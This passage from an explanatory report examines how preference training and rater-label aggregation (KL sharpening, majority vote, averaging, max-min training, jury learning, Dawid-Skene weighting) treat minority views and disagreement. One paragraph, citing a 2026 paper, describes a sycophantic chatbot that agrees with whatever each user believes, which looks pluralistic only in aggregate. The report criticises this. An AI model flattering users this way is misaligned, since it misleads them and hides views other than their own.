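These figures apply to training with a perfect reward model and unlimited time. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the chatbot closer to the reference model. The value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

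Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising the average score, and argues that the penalty only pushes back against it. The formula supports the second view. Without the penalty, the chatbot would always give A, even on a 51–49 split. With a penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, it would match the raters' shares exactly. But the penalty pulls the chatbot towards the reference model, which may be nowhere near the raters' distribution.

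### How an answer can disappear

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, but the reference model gives A only 1% of the time and B the other 99%. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives A about 1.5% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 37%. But if the reference model instead gives A 99% of the time, a chatbot trained with β = 0.1 gives B only about once in 5,700 responses, although 40% of raters prefer it.

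Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever the raters think of it, even if the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with other divergences from the same family does not remove the bias.

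One experiment tested how lopsided real reference models are by having Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, then comparing the probabilities that the reference model gave to the two responses. In many pairs, one response had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

This comparison probably overstates how often opinions disappear. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. But an opinion can be worded in a huge number of ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. A particular paragraph supporting a policy can be a million times less likely than a particular sentence opposing it, even if the model supports the policy in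 half its responses.

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model that could give only two responses. The model initially gave the less popular response 23% of the time, although a third of the simulated population preferred it. Reinforcement learning drove that share towards zero. A stronger KL penalty could only hold it near 23%, and no setting produced the correct 33%. A different loss, which directly compared the model's relative probabilities for two responses with the raters' choices, did reach 33%.

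### From survey answers in 2023 to one-word answers in 2026

Opinion surveys gave an early sign of sharpening in a real system. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls to nine language models and compared the models' answer probabilities with the distribution of the public's answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers were further from the public's than those of davinci, an OpenAI model without that training.

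The researchers then sharpened the real distributions of political groups so that each group's most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, for example, which is more uniform than Democrats' own answers. A test that compared only the most common answers would have found the model highly representative of Democrats.

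The problem persists in 2026. Wu and colleagues, whose persona method an earlier section described, examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. In 56.8% of its country-question pairs, no option had more than 60% support. On these pairs, models prompted directly put too much probability on one option. In one case, the model concentrated its probability on a single answer even though the most popular option had only 30% support.

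The broadest recent evidence concerns choices with nothing at stake. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. For the tree prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

People also have favourites, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the first examples that US students gave when tested around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named their own. The students were a narrow group, and a more varied sample of people would probably have made the gap larger.

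Answers became more conventional over successive releases in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from the common answers. Parikh found no clear trend across all the families after separating small models from large ones.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Parikh also tested three series of open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The results for the largest series, OLMo 3.1 32B, show how often each copy gave the answer most common among the 105 models:

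| Stage | Share of answers matching the most common one |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on text only | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Most of the change came before any training on preferences. The other two series also changed most at supervised fine-tuning, and in one of them the later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers. Part of the change at supervised fine-tuning comes from learning to answer the question, since a pretrained model may continue the text in some other way. The pretrained models already ranked the most common answer above its main rivals in 56% to 68% of categories.

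This result need not contradict the sharpening formula, which describes preference training, because the formula predicts little change when raters have no preference. An exactly even vote leaves the reference probabilities unchanged, and few raters can have preferred a response because it named an oak instead of a maple. The census is therefore a weak test of what happens to contested opinions. Parikh also notes that other research, using a different measure, found that preference training was the stage that made a model's answers more alike.

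The census does show that the reference model can already favour a narrow mix of answers before preference training begins. A fix that only weakens sharpening would then preserve that mix, even though no rater asked for it.

### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. The new objective is

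average score + entropy of π

The best solution makes the log odds of answer A over answer B equal to the difference between their scores, so a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 mix of answers, and the reference model has no effect on the mix. Applied to every response, the entropy bonus would also reward the model for spreading probability over countless strings of gibberish. The practical version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model and keeps the old penalty for the rest.

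The mismatch between the trained chatbot's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. Zero would be a perfect match. The remaining mismatch is large. A chatbot would score 1.57 if it put all the probability on one of the two responses when the reward model predicted that only 21% of raters would prefer it.

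The better match also had drawbacks. In the Llama experiment, average response length rose from 108 to 254, and perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its own text higher probability, rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method that rewards entropy. The test used the reward model as its standard, so it does not show that the answers came closer to what people wanted.

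Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two parts of the KL penalty. The cross-entropy part discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely, and the entropy part encourages variety. Giving each its own weight changes the objective to

average score + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best solution is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Setting α to 1 stops the sharpening, and a small β weakens the reference model's influence. In the earlier example, where the reference model gave the majority's favourite 1% of the time, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would raise the favourite's share to about 49%, not far from the raters' 60%.

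In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than the usual remedy of making each word choice more random, which soon produces nonsense. But quality also declined as α approached 1, and the best results came from values between the standard setting and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the ratings caused the decline. If a dissenting vote is a mistake, reproducing it 40% of the time makes the chatbot worse, and some sharpening removes the error, as a majority vote would.

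*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model currently gives that answer. The reward for an answer therefore falls as the answer becomes more common, and the model ends up giving each answer with probability proportional to its original reward. Reproducing a 60–40 split would require original rewards in the ratio 60 to 40. Bradley–Terry scores record that split as a difference of 0.41, so developers would have to convert them first.

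### Training on distributions directly

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, start from the pretrained model and use no reward. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including survey answers, chat preferences, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. Training with a cross-entropy loss moves it towards the source's distribution.

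On GlobalOpinionQA, which was not in the training data, they measured the distance between each model's answers and the real survey shares (lower is better):

| Model | Pretrained | Standard chat version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, the standard chat versions were further from the target distribution than the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained models in 10 comparisons, matched them in 10 and did worse in one. Most of its advantage over the chat models therefore comes from avoiding the damage done by standard chat training, and a smaller part from learning to match distributions better.

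The tuning also increased variety. When asked for 100 outputs on tasks with many correct answers, the tuned Gemma model produced an average of 40.5 different valid ones, compared with 6.2 from its standard chat version. But the tuned models did worse than standard chat models on general tests of ability, and they often ignored instructions such as a length limit. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and covering a distribution conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

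Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to style in *PolyAlign*. They sort English and Chinese conversations by language, type of exchange, type of response and length, and give every group equal weight in fine-tuning. In a second stage, they add preference training that penalises responses whose linguistic features fall outside the usual human range for their group. One of the two stages had the best overall score in seven of eight tests on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

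The second stage is weaker evidence for matching distributions. It scored below ordinary fine-tuning in all eight tests on the study's direct measure of similarity to human text. The penalty may explain this, because it only requires each feature to fall within the middle 80% of human values. A model that always wrote replies of average length would incur no length penalty, although people's replies vary. The study is also about how responses are written, so it does not show whether the method would preserve a split in opinion.

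### Three meanings of pluralism

These methods aim for a chatbot whose answers match the share of a population holding each view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of three ways a chatbot can reflect disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, where 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

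Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views in one answer, so the chatbot would set out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does, so half of the people who ask would hear the case for broad expansion.

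Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include in an Overton answer, and listing them side by side can make a fringe view seem as credible as the others. A chatbot that answers as a member of some group may stereotype that group. A chatbot that expresses views in the same proportions as a population has to repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, and if it has users in many countries, there is no obvious population to match.

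A model can also match the overall distribution while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split. A narrow range of answers can also be accurate, because people sometimes agree.

### A random draw or a report of the split?

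Even a chatbot whose answers matched the population's views perfectly might serve its users badly. If it gave answer A to 60% of users and answer B to 40%, each would hear one view without being told that others disagree. Someone who asked twice might get opposite advice. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that such "sampling hides the plurality it is supposed to represent", and favours a single answer that brings the different positions together.

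Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion each user expresses will look pluralistic in the aggregate, because its answers across all users will match the users' opinions. Yet no user will meet a view other than their own, so they conclude that disagreement has to be visible within the conversation.

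This objection is persuasive for contested questions of fact, policy or morality. A person who wants to know whether car-free streets are a good idea learns more from the three positions and their support than from one position picked at random. A random draw is easier to defend when the user wants one item from a large set of good ones. A report that 30% of writers would set the story at sea doesn't help someone who asked for a story, and a story loses much of its value if everyone gets the same one.

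Variety can also help a model find a right answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, when 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use another method. A sharpened model may try the other method every time. In their experiments on hard school mathematics problems, the model with more entropy solved 10% more problems than the model with standard training when each had 128 attempts. On easier problems, the model with standard training did best.

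Asking a model for something different helps less than one might expect. In an earlier version of the census, with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The request mostly replaced one favourite with two others. Short answers, and simulations of how a population would respond to a survey, also need a model that can spread its answers, because they leave no room to discuss every view.

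Sharpening is less of a problem for answers that report a split. The formula applies to whole responses, and one possible response is a balanced account of the disagreement. If 80% of raters prefer that account to a one-sided answer, sharpening makes the chatbot give it almost every time. The 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues suggests that human feedback may already have this effect to the extent that people like balanced answers. The survey of social choice by Halpern and colleagues lists other outputs that a chatbot could be trained to give in the same way, such as a set of separate answers or a statement that people with different views could all accept.

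Stating how much support each view has would help to prevent false balance, but language models often misjudge that support, as the earlier tests on contested items showed. A chatbot that reports a split should therefore either draw on survey figures or describe the positions without numbers.

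## What do minority views lose under each summary?

Suppose ten raters judge 100 answers, and the same four disagree with the other six every time. A majority vote produces 100 hard labels that all match the judgments of the six, and the labels would be the same if the four had never been asked.

They would also be the same if the four dissenters had been different people each time, with every rater in the majority for about 60 answers. The vote counts would be 6–4 every time in both cases, so even they don't show whether the same raters are always in the minority.

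Small panels partly hide what minority views lose, because when the population splits 60–40, a panel of three often sides with the minority by chance. Hiring more raters makes the labels more accurate, but the minority view then prevails less often.

Smaller groups may not get a vote. If a group makes up 10% of the raters, 73% of three-person panels will include none of its members. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that recruiting a diverse pool is not enough, because few of the people with a relevant background will judge the items they know about.

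The median does no better when there are two camps, since it always falls within the larger one.

### How often a minority wins under averaging

Averaging scores lets a minority win if its preference is strong enough. If a share α of the raters prefers one of two answers and the rest prefer the other, the minority's choice gets the higher mean when the gap between the minority's scores for the two answers is more than (1 − α)/α times the majority's gap. A 40% minority needs a gap more than 1.5 times the majority's, a 30% minority about 2.3 times, and a 10% minority nine times.

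In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculate how often this happens when developers average people's value models, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars. They assume there are two groups and that everyone in a group gives the same weights to the features of an outcome. If outcomes have two features, a group's weights form an arrow on a page, and the group prefers whichever outcome lies further in the arrow's direction. When outcomes vary equally in every direction, groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree on φ/180 of the pairs of outcomes.

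The averaged arrow lies between the two. If the groups' arrows are equally long, its angle from the majority's arrow is

θ = arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)]

and the minority wins a share θ/φ of the disputes. For a 30% minority at a right angle to the majority, θ is arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23.2°, so the minority wins 23.2/90 = 26% of disputes. At 150°, θ is 18.8° and the minority wins 13%.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
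|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minority's share falls because groups with nearly opposite arrows usually care about the same differences to about the same degree, so a 30% minority rarely cares 2.3 times as much as the majority. Groups whose arrows are at a right angle care about different things, so in more of their disputes one side cares a lot and the other hardly at all.

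One defence of averaging is that the minority wins the disputes in which it has the most at stake compared with the majority, but this holds only if the arrows' lengths reflect how much people care. In the Moral Machine model, people who waver get smaller weights, so a hesitant minority would win even less often than in the table.

### What happens when groups exaggerate

Feffer and colleagues also let each group report any arrow of the same length, true or not. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences.

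In the right-angle example, the majority can turn its reported arrow 25.4° away from the minority's. This cancels the minority's sideways pull, because 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, and the minority's share of disputes drops from 26% to zero. The minority cannot counter this by changing its own report, because its honest report already pulls the average as far as any report could.

The majority provably wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. When the groups are close to opposite and similar in size, no such equilibrium exists, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report. This happens when the angle between the groups is at least about 155° for a 30% minority, or about 138° for a 40% minority.

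People can judge how much to exaggerate their views only if they know roughly where the average lies and how large the groups are. Paid raters who see one pair of answers at a time rarely know either, but organised participants in a public consultation might.

Taking the median of each weight separately lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person picked at random gives the minority exactly its proportional share of influence on average, and nobody gains by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance when the decision is important.

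### What a distribution keeps

A soft label records that 40% of raters objected, but a majority-vote rule applied to it later discards their objection. Small groups fare even worse. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and only its members object to an answer, the soft label shows at most 10% objection, so a rule that blocks answers at 30% won't block that one. In chatbot training, sharpening can also remove a minority's answer after the reward model has correctly recorded the support for it.

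*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares models trained on hard and soft labels from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate and offensive language. Both models were about 80% accurate on posts where the raters agreed and 58% accurate where they disagreed. A third model, with a separate output for each annotator, had a larger gap of 28 percentage points. The paper concludes that developers need to change how they collect labels.

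The result is weak evidence that soft labels failed the minority. Accuracy is measured against one correct label per post, so a model gets no credit for predicting that some raters would dissent. On posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, the per-annotator model was at least less confident in its mistakes, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the hard-label model. That would help a moderator find the doubtful cases.

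### When the discarded answer also had a majority

Picking a single winner can also discard answers that most raters like. This happened for 79% of the 107 prompts in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, which had three raters per prompt.

One prompt was about a village proverb. All three raters accepted an answer that gave practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. The first answer won, so every rater still had an answer they accepted when the second was dropped.

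Raters accepted the winning answers in 286 of 321 cases, so if every rater had been given the winner, only 11% of cases would have involved an answer the rater had rejected. The study therefore mostly found a loss of variety, and often of a second answer that a majority accepted, rather than the loss of a minority's only acceptable answer.

The panels are too small to show how often other people would reject the winning answers, and new raters might reject them much more often than the panels did. Even if raters had accepted answers at random, at the study's overall rate of 65%, picking the best of three answers would have left only about 13% rejections.

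Small panels also make the count of discarded answers sensitive to the scoring rules. Answers tied for first place on 41% of prompts, so the tie-break rule decided which one was kept. If an answer counted as acceptable only when all three raters accepted it, the share of prompts with several acceptable answers would fall from 79% to 21%. The measure also never counts the loss of an answer that only one rater accepted, although such an answer is the closest thing to a minority view in a panel of three.

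### Who gets outvoted

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well individual raters agreed with the majority label on eight tasks. In the disgust-detection task, 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

On a sentiment task, White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations from 1,481 raters, so its p-value of 0.03 may overstate the certainty.

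A small average gap can hide larger disagreements on the items that matter most to a group. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) focus on texts that may insult a particular group, whose members are often too few to form a majority of raters. They trained one model to predict which group a text targets and another to predict how individual raters would score its offensiveness from 0 to 4. Using raters' demographics and survey answers reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean score from 0.76 to 0.59.

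Race alone did not improve predictions of individual scores. Race combined with two survey answers, on how the rater uses social media and whether they consider toxic posts a problem, predicted scores as well as a full set of demographic details did. Attitudes and experience may therefore be as useful as demographic categories for identifying outvoted raters.

Later work also finds modest average differences between broad groups. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, most chosen because earlier raters had disagreed. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

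Narrower groups were sometimes more distinctive. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A developer who compared only broad categories would have missed most of that difference.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined what majority voting removes from safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted simple rules to each demographic group's votes, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White raters, graduates and Gen Z, each the largest group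 in its category.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, concludes that majority voting typically produces a Western, White, male perspective. However, which views majority voting loses depends on who was recruited as raters. The evidence here partly supports the review's claim about race but not its claim about gender, since women were the larger group in the safety data and Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant gender gap.

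Whether a minority group is stricter than the majority also depends on the question. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Black participants in the study by Ali and colleagues gave chatbot responses higher scores for emotional awareness than White participants did.

### Answers that nobody could choose

A view can also be lost before anyone votes, if none of the candidate answers expresses it. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" might want comfort that draws on their faith. If every candidate answer is secular, the rater has to pick a secular one, and the data show only which of them the rater preferred.

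*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how common this is by asking 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers expressed different values along two dimensions, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country, but 21 language models answering in English almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

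Preference datasets usually offer raters up to four answers. When researchers drew four answers from the same model, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

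Models fine-tuned to favour one of these values beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time when the candidates were deliberately varied, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when the candidates came from ordinary sampling. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so this shows what a model can learn from each kind of dataset, not whether real users would like the outcome. Still, no summary can recover a preference that raters could not express, and generating varied candidates takes little more than a longer prompt.

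### Training for the worst-off group

The most direct protection is to change what training maximises. Max-min training learns a separate reward model r_u for each group u, then looks for the chatbot π that gives the best result to whichever group does worst:

maximise over π the smallest, over groups u, of [average r_u − β × KL(π‖π_ref)]

Suppose each of two camps scores its own favourite answer 8 and the other camp's favourite 2. Without the penalty, a chatbot trained with max-min would give each answer half the time, so both camps would average 5. If everyone scored a third answer 6, the chatbot would give that one instead. A chatbot trained on the mean would give the larger camp's favourite if that camp had more than two-thirds of the raters, and the third answer otherwise.

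Max-min training ignores a group's size, so the half-and-half split would be the same whether the smaller camp had 40% of the raters or 0.1%. It also rewards exaggeration. If the smaller camp reports a score of 0 for the other side's favourite, it appears worse off, and its own favourite's share rises from 50% to 57%. Feffer and colleagues note that a related method, which minimises the largest loss to any group, may be open to the same tactic.

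Comparisons may not show which group is worst off, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves the fit to its choices unchanged but can change which group has the lowest score. Low quantiles had the same problem in the college-aid example.

Small groups also supply little data, which makes their reward models unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment on film reviews in which a simulated majority preferred positive reviews and a simulated minority preferred short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it close to parity. The method therefore worked least well for the smallest groups, which are also the most likely to be outvoted.

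One method learns a set of common features from everyone's judgements and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. In experiments, this raised win rates by up to 20% over an earlier method. It should help most when the groups share most of their values, and less when a minority cares about something that hardly affects anyone else's choices. Developers still need to know which group each rater belongs to, or infer it from the ratings.

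### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets users choose whose judgments the system reflects. A model predicts how each rater would judge an item, partly from the rater's demographics. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system returns the jury's predicted verdict and how its members split.

Suppose a post offends 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 30% of everyone else. Overall, 35% of people find it offensive, so a majority vote would keep it. If half the seats on a jury are reserved for that group, the expected share of jurors who find it offensive is 55%, and the post would be removed. The user has to state this weighting openly, which makes it easier to challenge than a weighting that depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

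The danger is that people will choose a jury to get the verdict they want. Fleisig and colleagues warn that users' backgrounds may influence their choice, and that users may not recognise whom a text targets. Their model picks the targeted group automatically, but in a check on 100 texts it named exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. They also warn against assuming that all members of a group agree, and recommend using predictions to decide where to consult real people rather than to replace them.

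### Spending more of the rating budget on some people

Developers who use AI labels for most comparisons still have to decide whose judgements to collect from people. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose ranking the possible questions by

expected error removed × person's weight × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

U measures how accurately the current labels reflect a person's preferences, and ε is a small constant. Developers set the weights, so they can favour a particular group. They also set ρ, which controls how much priority goes to people whom the AI labels represent badly. At ρ = 1, priority depends only on the error and the weight. With the researchers' alternative setting of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a person with U = 0.75 gets about 59% more priority than one with U = 0.85.

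The test used enough human labels to cover 20% of the comparisons. At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a group with 10% of the people gave it over a third of those labels, enough to cover about two-thirds of its comparisons. The accuracy score for the group's labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but the average across everyone fell, as did the score of the worst-represented tenth. With the weight still doubled, setting ρ to −5 made these declines smaller but reduced the group's gain to about 4 points.

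The choice of whom to favour made much less difference after training, and it mattered less than choosing informative questions. Ding and colleagues compared chatbots trained under four settings in two of the datasets. Each measure of how well the chatbots predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points.

The training experiments are only a limited test of protecting minority views, because they used synthetic people and preferences, and the favoured group was picked at random, so its members had no particular outlook in common. Extra labels for a real minority might change the chatbot more, but they might not. They only make the record of the minority's preferences more accurate, and training can still produce a chatbot that follows the majority's.

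### Which groups count

All of these protections require someone to decide which groups to protect. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who divided almost evenly over whether to keep privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples or treat everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Grouping people by ethnicity or by region would therefore protect different views. Neither grouping would protect Malay respondents who held the minority view among Malays.

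Including more groups can also block more harmless answers. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's safety policy, so that it catches whatever any of those groups considers harmful. If developers did this for 30 groups, and each group's rules had an independent 5% chance of flagging a harmless answer by mistake, the combined policy would block 79% of harmless answers.

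Such additions also can only make a policy stricter, so they don't help a minority that wants the chatbot to say something the majority would block, such as a community whose everyday speech sounds offensive to outsiders. If one group wants an answer blocked and another wants it allowed, no single policy can protect both, and a person may belong to both groups.

Developers can only protect groups they can identify. Asking raters about their religion or sexual orientation may put off the people whose views are missing, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that in countries where a group faces persecution, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely. Grouping raters by how they vote avoids those questions, but it needs many judgements from each person, and a small minority may not supply enough judgements to be detected as a group.

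## Which disagreements should be kept, and which resolved?

Whether developers should resolve a six-to-four split among raters depends on why they asked them. If they hired the raters to apply a company rule, the four dissenters have probably misapplied it. But if they wanted to know what users think, they should keep the four dissenting views as part of the result.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

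The InstructGPT researchers gave their raters the first role. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. In its 2022 work on helpful and harmless chatbots, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as gathering evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, where the main question is whose judgement should count.

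Authority is the hardest role to establish. Coyne argues that a lone rater has none. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to be bound by the group's decisions, including those they dislike.

### A summary for each role

Coyne's advice on combining judgements is mostly about whether to keep a single verdict or the percentage on each side. The last column of the table extends this advice by listing a specific summary that would suit each role.

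| Role of the raters | Coyne's advice | A summary that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | A single verdict is usually enough | The label closest to the designers' standard |
| Give evidence about a fact | A single verdict is usually enough | An estimate that gives reliable raters more weight |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Keep the percentages | The soft label from a representative sample |
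| Exercise authority | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point | A vote, or a mix of answers, under a rule agreed in advance |

In the first role, a vote is only a substitute for asking the designers, who can overrule it. Developers can test each rater on items the designers have labelled. A close vote is still useful, because it may show that the designers' rule is unclear.

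When raters represent a community, neither that test nor a high rate of agreement is a sign of quality, because a good sample of a divided population should disagree.

Coyne's case for majority rule is strongest when people vote on many issues and each has a chance to be in the majority. That condition fails if the same four raters lose on all 100 answers, as in the earlier example. The case for the minority protections described in the last section is then stronger.

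Some combinations of roles make no sense. For example, developers who remove raters for disagreeing with them cannot then present the remaining raters as the public's representatives. Coyne also suspects that unclear roles cause some of the disagreement. InstructGPT's instructions asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Developers can resolve that kind of disagreement by adding a sentence to the instructions that says which standard to apply.

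### Weighting raters by reliability

When the question is factual, some raters know more than others, but an ordinary vote counts them all equally. The standard remedy comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

Their model gives each rater a table of error rates. Let θ_m(j|k) be the chance that rater m answers j when the true label is k, and let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k. If the raters answer j₁, j₂ and so on, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

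π_k × θ₁(j₁|k) × θ₂(j₂|k) × …

Suppose three raters check whether an answer contains a factual error, and half of all answers do. One rater is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If the first reports an error and the others don't, the odds that there is one are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)² = 8.4 to 1

or 89%, so the expert outweighs the majority. The table also corrects for bias. If a rater reports an error in 90% of faulty answers and in 80% of sound ones, a report from that rater means very little.

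Nobody has to know the error rates in advance, because the method estimates them together with the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula that updates the error rates in each round:

θ_m(j|k) = (expected number of items of type k that rater m labelled j) / (expected number of items of type k)

The expected numbers are sums of the label probabilities from the first formula. In the first round, the raters' vote shares can stand in for those probabilities.

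The method relies on strong assumptions, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out. Every item has one true label, each rater's error rates stay constant, and raters err independently once the true label is fixed. The model also needs enough items to estimate a table of error rates for every rater. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the tables with a simpler description of each AI judge: its sensitivity to quality and its thresholds for each score. This matched or beat Dawid and Skene's model on large test sets, and its advantage grew as the sets shrank towards a few hundred items.

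More data cannot fix a wrong assumption about the truth. Suppose the same six raters disagree with the same four on every answer, and the six approve half of the answers. The model starts from the vote shares, which give the majority a 60% chance of being right. The first update then gives each of the six an accuracy of 60% and each of the four an accuracy of 40%. A vote from a rater who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite label, so the four dissenting votes now count in the majority's favour. The odds that the majority is right become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98% after a single round. If the four were expressing a conviction, the method has counted their votes as support for the label they rejected.

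### What raters disagree about

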